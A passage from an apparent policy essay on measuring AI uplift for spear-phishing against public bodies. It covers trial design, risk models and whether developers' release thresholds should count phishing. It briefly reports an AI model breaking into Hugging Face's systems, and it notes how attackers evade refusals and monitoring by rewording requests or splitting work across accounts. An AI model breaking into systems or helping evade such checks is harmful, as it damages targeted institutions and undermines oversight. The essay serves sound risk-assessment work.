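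Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network, including AI summaries in search results, but 4 of the 76 people in that group still reported occasionally using AI. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. However, such contamination usually makes a model look less useful than it is, because the baseline includes some of its help. A phishing trial with human writers would have to watch for this closely, since anyone with a phone can easily get a draft from a chatbot. The guidelines recommend recording which tools people actually use instead of assuming they followed instructions.

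Incentives can distort the human baseline too. The biology participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study protocol, but a criminal earns nothing from an email that fails. Human writers in a phishing trial should receive a bonus each time a target enters credentials, because otherwise their results will partly reflect how hard people try for a flat fee.

The participants' expertise also affects what a trial can show. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may fail to notice a model's mistakes or may not know what to ask next. In the one task where they checked, heavier use of the models did not predict success. Gupta and colleagues limited expertise by setting a minimum and, more importantly, a maximum level of education for participants. A phishing trial should likewise report results for beginners and professional testers separately, because an average of the two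 would describe neither group. The user's skill matters less with a fully automatic tool, because the builder has already supplied most of the skill needed.

The biology trial was also too small, because its planners expected far too many people to succeed. They assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core sequence. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Phishing researchers could easily make the same mistake, because click rates in public bodies vary so much. At the click rate of 0.05% in the US House's phishing simulation, detecting a doubling would take about 47,000 people per group. Researchers should therefore run a small pilot first to estimate the click rate.

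The low completion rate also hid some progress. People with models got further in 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, even though they did not finish more often. A phishing trial that recorded only compromises could likewise miss a large increase in clicks, so trials should record every step.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and argues that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, and that the studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour, because regulators are not yet using the results for go/no-go decisions. That is reasonable for a small laboratory study, where watching people work may reveal more than counting successes. But phishing trials can count thousands of clicks with little effort, and risk models need rates with known margins of error. Questionnaires can still help explain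 the numbers if enough people answer them, but very few did in Braunschweig.

Whichever approach researchers take, others need to know what they did. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, gives preliminary advice on uplift studies but does not yet cover all the details such studies may need to report.

### A trial for public bodies

A useful first aim would be to detect a rise in the click rate from 6% to 10%, close to the difference in Braunschweig. The number of people needed in each group, or arm, is approximately

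n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.06 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.90] / (0.10 − 0.06)² ≈ 720

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The two arms together need about 1,440 people, but the House of Commons has only 650 members. Splitting them into two groups of 325 would lower the chance of detecting the difference to 47%. A trial of that size could reliably detect only a doubling of the click rate.

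The 2026 guidelines recommend a false-alarm limit of 0.5% for new claims about AI, because early studies set precedents and researchers can analyse the same data in many ways. They allow a looser limit for direct replications and very large trials registered in advance. The table shows the effect of the stricter limit and of choosing a later outcome. It assumes that a quarter of people who click enter credentials and, purely for illustration, that one in ten of those entries leads to a compromise.

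| Outcome | Rates compared | People per arm, 5% limit | People per arm, 0.5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 6% and 10% | 720 | 1,220 |
| Credential entry | 1.5% and 2.5% | 3,070 | 5,210 |
| Compromise | 0.15% and 0.25% | 31,300 | 53,100 |

Credential entry would be the better main outcome if enough institutions took part. In a smaller trial, researchers should use clicks as the main outcome and report credential entries without drawing firm conclusions from them. Under the guidelines, researchers should choose one main outcome before they start, so that they can't pick whichever turns out most striking.

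A trial with four arms of 1,220 people needs nearly 4,900 participants, about as many as work in a hundred town halls of fifty. The obvious way to reach that number is to pool participants from many institutions, each of which would have to approve its own part. The analysis should compare people within each institution first and then combine the results, so that a town hall with unusually careful staff does not distort them.

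The four arms would receive:

- a generic email
- an email with the same sender and request, but with details that fit only the recipient's type of job
- an email that an older open-weight model has tailored to the recipient
- an email that a current model has tailored to the recipient

Every arm of a trial should use the same lures. In Braunschweig, the tailored and generic emails made different requests, so nobody can tell how many of the extra clicks came from the personal details. If the requests match, those details become the main difference between the arms. The drawback is that a better model may owe much of its advantage to choosing a better story, which this design would not measure. A later trial could let each model choose its own story, and the change in the gap between models would show how much that choice contributes.

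Researchers should group recipients by how much public information exists about them, then randomise within each group. They should measure that information by counting facts that a person has checked. The Braunschweig team used the length of a model-written profile, which is a rougher measure. Arms of equal size would also make the estimate more precise. If the team had split the same number of delivered emails equally between tailored and generic mail, the interval for its ratio of 1.8 would have run from about 1.4 to 2.2 instead of from 1.25 to 2.5.

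Comparing two models takes more people than comparing tailored mail with generic mail, unless the newer model is much better. If the older model gets clicks from 10% of recipients and the newer one from 15%, arms of 1,220 people are large enough even under the stricter limit. If the newer model gets only 13%, each arm needs about 3,000. The researchers must also keep both models fixed during the trial. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through theirs, which kept it up to date but made it harder to tell which models the result applies to. Researchers have less reason to switch models in a phishing trial that lasts two weeks.

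The trial should record as outcomes both the share of recipients who report each kind of email and the time until the first report from each office, because a tailored email does more damage if people are slower to report it. Someone who recognises a phishing email may also warn a colleague in a different arm of the trial, which could bias the comparison.

Assigning whole offices to the same arm prevents most of this spillover, but it takes more people because colleagues tend to behave alike. The required number grows by a factor of

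1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of people in an office and r measures how similar their behaviour is, from 0 to 1. With offices of ten and a similarity of 0.05, chosen here for illustration, the factor is 1.45 and the trial needs about 7,100 people instead of 4,900.

Sending each person several simulated phishing emails over a year would reduce the number of people needed, which would suit a parliament because it cannot recruit more members. But clicking on one simulated email can change how someone responds to the next, so researchers would have to randomize the order of the emails and account for earlier clicks in the analysis.

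The main click rate should include everyone to whom the researchers sent an email, even if it was not delivered. This keeps the groups as randomisation formed them. Excluding undelivered emails could make the groups less comparable, since in Braunschweig more of the model's generic emails than of the tailored ones failed to arrive. The click rate among delivered emails can serve as a check.

### From click rates to expected harm

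Even a perfect trial would not show how much damage a model causes in a year. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate that from four quantities:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented case, 50 groups each attack 20 town halls a year, 10% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $40,000, so the expected harm is $4 million a year. If a model raises the success rate to 15% and cheaper emails double the number of attempts, the expected harm rises to $12 million. A phishing trial could help estimate the 15% success rate, but it would not show whether criminals would make twice as many attempts.

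Here, the chance of success is for a whole attack, not a single email. Multiplying harm by 1.8 would therefore overstate the danger to a large ministry, where somebody will probably click anyway.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of this kind, each covering one type of cyberattack. They broke each attack into steps and estimated the risk when attackers use little or no AI. For one type, they then asked nine security experts how these estimates would change if attackers had a model with a given score on two hacking benchmarks. The experts answered, discussed their disagreements and answered again. For the other eight types, language models gave the estimates in place of the experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. The researchers then drew thousands of random values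 from the estimated ranges to produce a range for the total risk.

In seven of the nine cases, AI raised the estimated risk. Experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. The simulated experts often gave lower estimates of uplift than the human experts and were more confident in them, which is a reason not to substitute them for people. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. A further problem for phishing is that a hacking benchmark does not measure how persuasively a model writes.

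An earlier pilot used a phishing scenario but did not estimate phishing uplift. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) described criminals who spear-phish a large company and then install malware. The experts estimated only the malware step and assumed that the phishing had already worked. They put the chance of success at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, compared with a baseline of 25% from forecasters in another study. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the task. The apparent uplift of five to ten percentage points therefore reflects a few people's opinions about writing malware.

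Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities affect others. In their phishing case, the nodes include how convincing the emails are, how well an attacker can target people and how many attacks AI makes possible. Each node has several possible states, each with a probability. When new evidence changes one node, the network recalculates the nodes connected to it.

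Experts' guesses fill the gaps in the data, and modellers can treat each guess as a set number of observations. Suppose experts expect 20% of tailored emails to draw a click, and the modellers give that guess the weight of 100 emails, so it counts as 20 clicks in 100. Adding the 330 clicks in 3,177 delivered emails from Braunschweig gives 350 in 3,277, or 10.7%, so the estimate now depends almost entirely on the data. If nobody has measured how often stolen credentials lead to a compromise, the experts' guess for that node stays unchanged.

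Mistakes in the evidence also carry over into a network's estimates. Jackson and colleagues compare the 54% click rate for automated emails with 12% for "traditional attacks", but the 12% comes from a single weak spam message sent to 26 people. Treating that difference as the effect of AI would make the network's estimate of the risk far too high. They also report that recorded phishing attacks rose by 311% between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, but the count does not show how many of them involved AI. They acknowledge that security companies may overstate threats to sell products. Their network is an illustration of the method, not a finished estimate.

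Google DeepMind's framework focuses on the resources an attack requires. Rodriguez and colleagues examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing. For each, they look for bottlenecks, the steps that require the most time, skill or money, and ask how much AI reduces those requirements. They compare this method to measuring inflation with a basket of goods and propose a "cost differential score" for each model.

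One advantage of this approach for phishing is that time and computing costs are easy to measure. The Braunschweig researcher spent most of the time on each email doing research, so research was a larger bottleneck than writing. But Rodriguez and colleagues accept that estimates of attackers' costs are subjective, and their own tests of a model consisted of 50 hacking challenges, which did not produce a click rate.

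All these methods need the same inputs, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

| Input | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| Time and computing cost per email | Measured, though with older models |
| Click rate for tailored and generic mail | Measured, mainly at universities |
| Share of clicks that lead to credential entry | Measured at two American universities |
| Share of credential entries that lead to compromise | Mostly guessed, and different for each login system |
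| Extra clicks from a current model | Extrapolated from older models |
| Number of attackers and attempts | Mostly expert judgement |
| Damage per successful attack | Partly from incident records, with wide gaps |

A better phishing trial would therefore remove only part of the uncertainty. Suppose that tailoring multiplies an attack's chance of success by between 1.25 and 2.5, and that experts think cheap emails will multiply the number of attacks by between 1 and 10. Total harm could rise by a factor of between 1.25 and 25. If a trial showed that the first multiplier was 1.8, total harm could still rise by a factor of between 1.8 and 18. To narrow that range further, public bodies would have to pool their counts of attempted attacks, including the ones that failed.

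## Whether phishing uplift should count in the decision to release a model

Developers must decide whether to release a model long before anyone can narrow that range. As of December 2026, the published rules of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would not require any of them to hold back a model solely because it wrote more successful phishing emails. That is defensible, since delaying a single model would prevent little of the harm. But the rules also give developers little reason to measure phishing, and a measured gain could justify less drastic steps than delay, such as watching accounts more closely and warning governments early.

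### What the current rules cover

A release threshold is a level of measured capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. Developers set most of these thresholds themselves. The main ones are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, but OpenAI (2026) still calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so its thresholds may change.

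| Rules | Where phishing could count | Level of harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | As part of an automated cyberattack | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | As part of a cyberattack; manipulation is still under study | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | As part of a high-impact cyberattack; an exploratory level for manipulation | "Severe scale", with no figure |
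| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Nowhere: no threshold for cyberattacks, fraud or manipulation of the public | Threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems |

OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. Tailored phishing is plausible and measurable. It is also arguably new, because OpenAI takes cost into account and nobody could tailor emails for three cents each in 2021. But it isn't severe enough. OpenAI's financial threshold for severe harm is hundreds of billions of dollars, and all the cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2025 cost its victims a little over $20 billion. Much of the damage is also reversible, since an administrator can lock a stolen account, though nobody can recall leaked case files.

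Until April 2025, OpenAI also tracked persuasion. It dropped the category because the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm, and now relies on usage rules and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator thezvi agreed that society has to deal with much of the problem, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. The old category's top level probably would not have covered phishing anyway, because it required a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their natural interest, while a phishing email only has to get one clerk in ten to open a link.

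Google's level for manipulation fits phishing poorly for a different reason. It describes a model that changes people's beliefs and behaviour as they interact with it, but the clerk who opens a phishing email has not interacted with the model that wrote it. An automated agent that answered her replies would fit the description better.

OpenAI's legal framework places help with known methods of attack in the lowest of three cyber tiers. To reach the middle tier, a model must remove bottlenecks for small groups of attackers, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Writing a spear-phishing email is only one step of such an operation.

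The laws mostly require developers to write such rules and follow them. Under California's SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). To comply with that law, Anthropic has a separate framework that does cover cyberattacks, along with weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require large developers to publish frameworks. Like SB 53, it is aimed at disasters costing $1 billion or more.

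The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering attacks on officials. Its definition of harmful manipulation includes using deception or personalised targeting on high-stakes decision-makers. This might cover a campaign to mislead ministers, but it would not cover the theft of a planning clerk's password. OpenAI, whose legal framework is also its public summary for the code, considers monitoring after release a better way to address manipulation than testing before release.

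Developers still ban phishing in their usage rules, and OpenAI says its safeguards address many harms below its definition of severe. The usage rules govern what users may do with a model after its release, and users who break them can lose their accounts.

Cyber ratings, which can delay a release, rest on hacking tests. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI pointed to capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find text hidden in a practice system. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives coding and cybersecurity tests and expert assessments as the company's reasons for not ruling out the Critical level for Astra. The UK AI Security Institute backed that rating in December, after Astra took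 over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. A model could become much better at deceiving clerks without its results on such tests changing.

### Two thresholds closer to phishing

A model's help with phishing could easily have met an earlier threshold for high risk. Jackson and colleagues report that OpenAI, in a 2023 draft of its framework, suggested treating a model as high-risk if it made people more than twice as productive at key cyber tasks, measured for instance by the time saved. OpenAI later dropped the criterion, and Jackson and colleagues do not know why.

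If writing lures had counted as a key task, the small models in the Braunschweig study would have crossed the threshold. Given the same working time, they would have drawn 3.8 times as many clicks as the researcher who wrote by hand. But Hazell's much older models had already produced emails to more than 600 MPs in a few hours. Nearly every language model since then would have crossed the threshold too, so a developer could not have used it to decide which model to hold back.

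Of the companies compared by Jackson and colleagues, only Meta had a threshold for fraud, in its 2025 framework. The threshold covered widespread economic damage from scams in which the swindler spends a long time winning the victim's trust. To reach it, a model would have to run the whole scam for much less than criminals charge each other for the service. Running the scam includes grooming the victim, maintaining its websites and accounts, working across several platforms and moving the money.

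A model that only writes the first email does a small part of that work, so a high click rate would not have crossed Meta's threshold. Meta's wording still suits phishing better than OpenAI's, because damage spread over thousands of victims can count. Meta also compares the model's cost with a price that attackers actually pay.

### Many small losses

The simplest reason to count phishing is that small losses add up. Suppose again that 50 criminal groups each attack 20 town halls a year, and that a model raises the yearly damage from $4 million to $12 million. At $40,000 per break-in, the extra $8 million comes from 200 separate incidents, none of which would make national news. Losses would reach $1 billion after 25,000 such break-ins, but even those would not meet the threshold in OpenAI's legal framework, because the $1 billion must come from a single incident. A lawyer might argue that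 one automated campaign against 25,000 offices is a single incident, but no developer's rules settle the point.

Criminals who pose as American government officials already cause losses on that scale, taking nearly $800 million in 2025. Jackson and colleagues rightly criticise company thresholds for concentrating on rare, novel attacks and so overlooking how AI changes the common ones. A threshold based only on the worst single incident will never cover a crime made up of many small thefts, however large the total.

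It doesn't follow that phishing should delay a release. Developers use strict thresholds for disasters that leave no chance to learn from the first case, whereas defenders can learn from thousands of early phishing cases. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues similarly that, as long as people can reach a model only through the developer's servers, small-scale cyber misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse, and the developer can then withdraw the model. This safeguard fails if nobody notices the misuse, and a town hall without security staff may not know that an attacker has taken over one of its accounts.

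The strictest thresholds also trigger very expensive responses. In August 2026, OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level, and another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and an open-ended hold on its largest planned run. Such measures would be out of proportion to $8 million a year in extra fraud. Annual totals are a good reason to measure phishing and spend money on preventing it, but they would have to be far larger to justify stopping work on a model that people also use for many other purposes.

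### What holding back one model would prevent

Marginal risk is the risk a new model adds beyond that of existing tools, including downloadable models. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues made it central to the debate about open-weight models in 2024, arguing that a study of misuse should compare a model with the tools attackers already have and take existing defences into account.

For phishing, the comparison weakens the case for delay. The factor of 1.8 in Braunschweig came from small open-weight models, which no developer can recall, so an attacker could get the full effect even if every company held back its next model. In the town hall example, a three-month delay would prevent at most $2 million in damage, and none if the attackers were already using open-weight models that worked as well.

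But this argument applies only to the effect that small models already have. In Braunschweig, they added about 4.5 clicks per hundred delivered emails, and a model that matched the human writer would add another 14, about three times as many. Even at the low end of the interval for the hand-tailored emails, this further increase would be larger than the one from small models.

Some of that gap has probably closed already, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with human experts in 2024. How much a new model would add depends on how it compares with the best open-weight model available at the time. None of the main field experiments made that comparison, so developers who say the marginal risk is zero and critics who say it is large are both guessing.

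Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing each model only with those already available can also let risk rise gradually. Stelling and colleagues found that several of the twelve company frameworks they assessed measured risk relative to competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry. One company can justify releasing its model by pointing to a rival's, and the rival can later do the same, so neither has to justify the total risk. The frameworks offered little protection against this, because none scored even 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept. Several companies have revised their frameworks since that assessment.

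Google defines uplift relative to a world without generative AI, and by that measure the small models in Braunschweig raised clicks by a factor of 1.8. When Google decides whether a risk is acceptable, it can also consider what other public models do. Compared with those models, a new model that was no better for phishing than the small ones would provide no uplift.

A developer needs to compare a new model with both a fixed baseline and existing models, because the two comparisons inform different decisions. The first shows how large the phishing problem has become, which matters to governments and to anyone paying for defences. The second shows whether holding back the new model would help. The objection that risk creeps up over successive models is a good reason to publish the fixed-baseline comparison every time, but it doesn't show that a delay by one company would reduce the total risk.

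Anthropic has adopted useful rules for arguments from marginal risk. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to what competitors have released. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by its small share of that risk, it must explain how its models compare with its rivals' and how that affected the decision. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

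OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first establish that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Both companies wrote these rules for catastrophic risks, but they could apply the same rules to phishing with little effort.

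### Honest and fraudulent emails look alike

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model, because whether text does harm depends on context the model doesn't have. They used phishing to illustrate this. Suppose a planning clerk gets an email, apparently from an architect, asking her to check some revised drawings before Tuesday's meeting. The wording could be the same whether the architect or a thief wrote it. The only difference is where the link leads, which the thief can decide after the model has written the email.

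Refusals therefore work badly against this kind of misuse. Suppose that one in every 10,000 requests for help with an email comes from a phisher, and that a filter blocks 90% of those requests but also 1% of the honest ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 90 from phishers and about 10,000 honest ones, or roughly 110 honest requests for each phishing request. A stricter filter would block even more honest requests, and phishers could reword theirs or switch to a downloadable model.

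This is a strong argument against relying on refusals, but developers have other safeguards. OpenAI's framework also lists monitoring use, to catch malicious users before they do too much harm, and giving access only to trusted people. Monitoring can cover more than the text of one email. An account that collects details on fifty council employees, invents a sender for each and then builds a copy of the council's login page looks quite different from an architect's account. A provider can sometimes connect such activities, as Google did when it recorded that the group UNC6418 had used Gemini to look up addresses shortly before sending phishing emails to them.

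Monitoring has limits too, because it can flag legitimate users and miss attackers. A charity that lobbies all 650 members of the House of Commons may research each one and write individual letters, as an attacker would. Attackers can divide the work among several accounts, or do the research with one company's model and the writing with another's. A developer would have to treat an unusual pattern of use as a reason for a person to review the account, not as proof of fraud.

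Because phishing emails resemble legitimate ones, a model may fail to refuse requests for them. This makes it more important to measure how well the model phishes, since attackers can use more of its ability when refusals fail.

Opponents of a threshold also say that phishing should be stopped at the mail system and the login. Defences do work best there, because a hardware token protects a clerk whether a person, an old model or a new one wrote the email, while a developer's safeguards protect her only from people who use that developer's model.

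However, many public bodies lack these defences and don't have the security budgets to get them quickly. Recommending security tokens to a town hall with one technician won't protect it next month, even if they are the better solution. A developer can't install tokens either, but it can warn public bodies about a model's phishing capabilities before attackers have access to it, and monitor its own accounts for phishing in the meantime.

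### Phishing as a way into larger attacks

Even if phishing causes too little harm by itself to cross a threshold, an attacker can use an official's account to do much greater harm. Cold Relic used stolen staff directories to deceive a second organisation, and a county's network may connect to a state's benefits system. On this view, the cyber threshold should cover phishing as one of the steps that can lead to a severe attack.

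*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends working through an attack stage by stage to find the bottlenecks where a model would help most. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) says a capability is worth testing if it removes a bottleneck, helps with the hardest part of the work or lets attackers operate on a much larger scale. Tailored phishing clearly meets the third criterion, but whether it removes a bottleneck depends on how else the attacker could get in.

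Suppose a model has a 20% chance of entering a town hall's network through a flaw in its software and a 30% chance of entering by phishing. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 44%

so phishing adds 24 percentage points. If the model is so good at finding flaws that the software route works 95% of the time, the chance with both is

1 − (0.05 × 0.7) = 96.5%

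and phishing adds only 1.5 points. These percentages are invented, but they show why a high hacking score can make phishing less important. Astra may already be in that position against badly maintained networks. Phishing adds most where an institution keeps its software up to date but its staff still log in with passwords.

Current tests give little idea of which case is more common. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Murray and colleagues' expert study of a phishing scenario assumed that the phishing had already worked. A model may therefore be rated highly for what it can do inside a network even if no one has tested whether it could get in by phishing.

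Another gap in OpenAI's cyber threshold is that its High level centres on automation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that a model could make human attackers far more effective before it automated anything. For example, a spy could do the hacking by hand and have a model write the message to a minister's assistant. The evidence so far suggests a modest gain for a well-staffed intelligence service, though, because such a service already has people who write good lures.

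### Uses for a phishing figure short of delay

Developers could publish a phishing figure with every major model without setting a threshold for action. Even a finding of no improvement would be useful, because public bodies would know they don't need to change their plans. Developers should compare each model with both the fixed baseline and the best open-weight model, and report a margin of error for each comparison.

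A click-rate cut-off would be premature. Gekker and colleagues argue that a capability threshold must be reasonably easy to measure, correspond closely to the danger, and be clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed it. Click rates are easy to measure, but their link to severe harm is weak. Experts could agree that a model had crossed a 15% line, but the same model might get 5% with one lure and 20% with another, so the result would depend more on the lure than on the model.

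A company can publish a figure with no cut-off and then do nothing about it. OpenAI's twofold criterion disappeared without a known explanation even though it was a definite number, and a figure with no cut-off would be even easier to drop. A company could reduce that risk by stating, before it sees the result, which findings would lead it to review its safeguards.

Monitoring accounts and warning governments need more justification than publishing a number does, but much less than delaying a release. These steps would be reasonable if, in a trial with real recipients, the new model's messages drew clearly more clicks than those of the best open-weight model, such as 15% against 10%. More recipients should also have entered their login details, since extra clicks that yield no passwords are of little use to an attacker.

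Field trials also take too long to finish before most releases, so a release threshold that depended on them would either delay most models or go unused. A developer can instead begin monitoring on the day of release and tighten it when the trial's results arrive. Until then, the developer would have to rely on quicker tests with simulated victims, preferably ones that researchers have checked against the behaviour of real employees.

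Google already has a principle that would support counting phishing uplift in release decisions. When a model reaches one of its thresholds, Google considers how often people have tried to misuse models in that way, and a long record of attempts, which phishing has, calls for stronger safeguards. Google has also begun to define lower levels for harms that are significant but not severe. So far these cover weapons and the risks from AI research and misalignment, but Google says it may add others, and phishing would fit naturally in a lower cyber level.

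Intensive monitoring costs money. OpenAI examines every piece of text its most capable research models produce in its own training and testing, and puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power it monitors. A developer looking for phishing could start with the far smaller number of accounts that write to many named officials, which should cost much less, though more ordinary users would have someone looking at their work.

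A warning would be most useful if it identified who was at risk. If the new model did better mainly against people with short public profiles, the developer should warn town halls first. If it also worked well with long profiles, where earlier models did poorly, parliaments and ministries would have more reason to act. The developer could describe the kind of pretext that worked without publishing the emails. Google's current commitment to inform governments applies only when a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, so a phishing result would not trigger it.

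Counting phishing towards the wider cyber rating would require evidence from whole attacks. Testers could give a model only a public body's website, have volunteers play the staff, and measure how often the model reached a set target, such as the payroll system, with and without phishing. Phishing should count towards the rating if it substantially raised the success rate against a network with current software and multi-factor logins. If the model succeeded just as often without phishing, a separate phishing score would count the same danger twice.

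The Frontier Model Forum also advises companies to specify the attacker in each scenario. A criminal with poor English and no contacts might depend on the model to write the email, while a foreign intelligence service might need it only for the hacking. The same test result could therefore justify a higher rating for the first scenario but not the second.

Delaying a release would make sense only if the new model were much better at phishing than anything attackers could already get, monitoring could not stop bulk use, and public bodies could make use of the extra time. The available evidence establishes none of these conditions for a model that stays on the developer's servers.

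Open-weight releases are a harder case because once people have downloaded a model, the developer can no longer monitor how they use it, close their accounts or withdraw it. OpenAI says that releasing a model's weights can require a new risk assessment, and that its tests should then allow for attackers who train the model further. If a model is clearly better at phishing than existing open-weight models, that should count for more in a decision to release its weights than in a decision to offer it only through accounts, because everyone would have permanent access to the improvement. Even then, delaying the release by a few weeks would help only if the developer told public bodies the release date and they used the time to switch on multi-factor logins.
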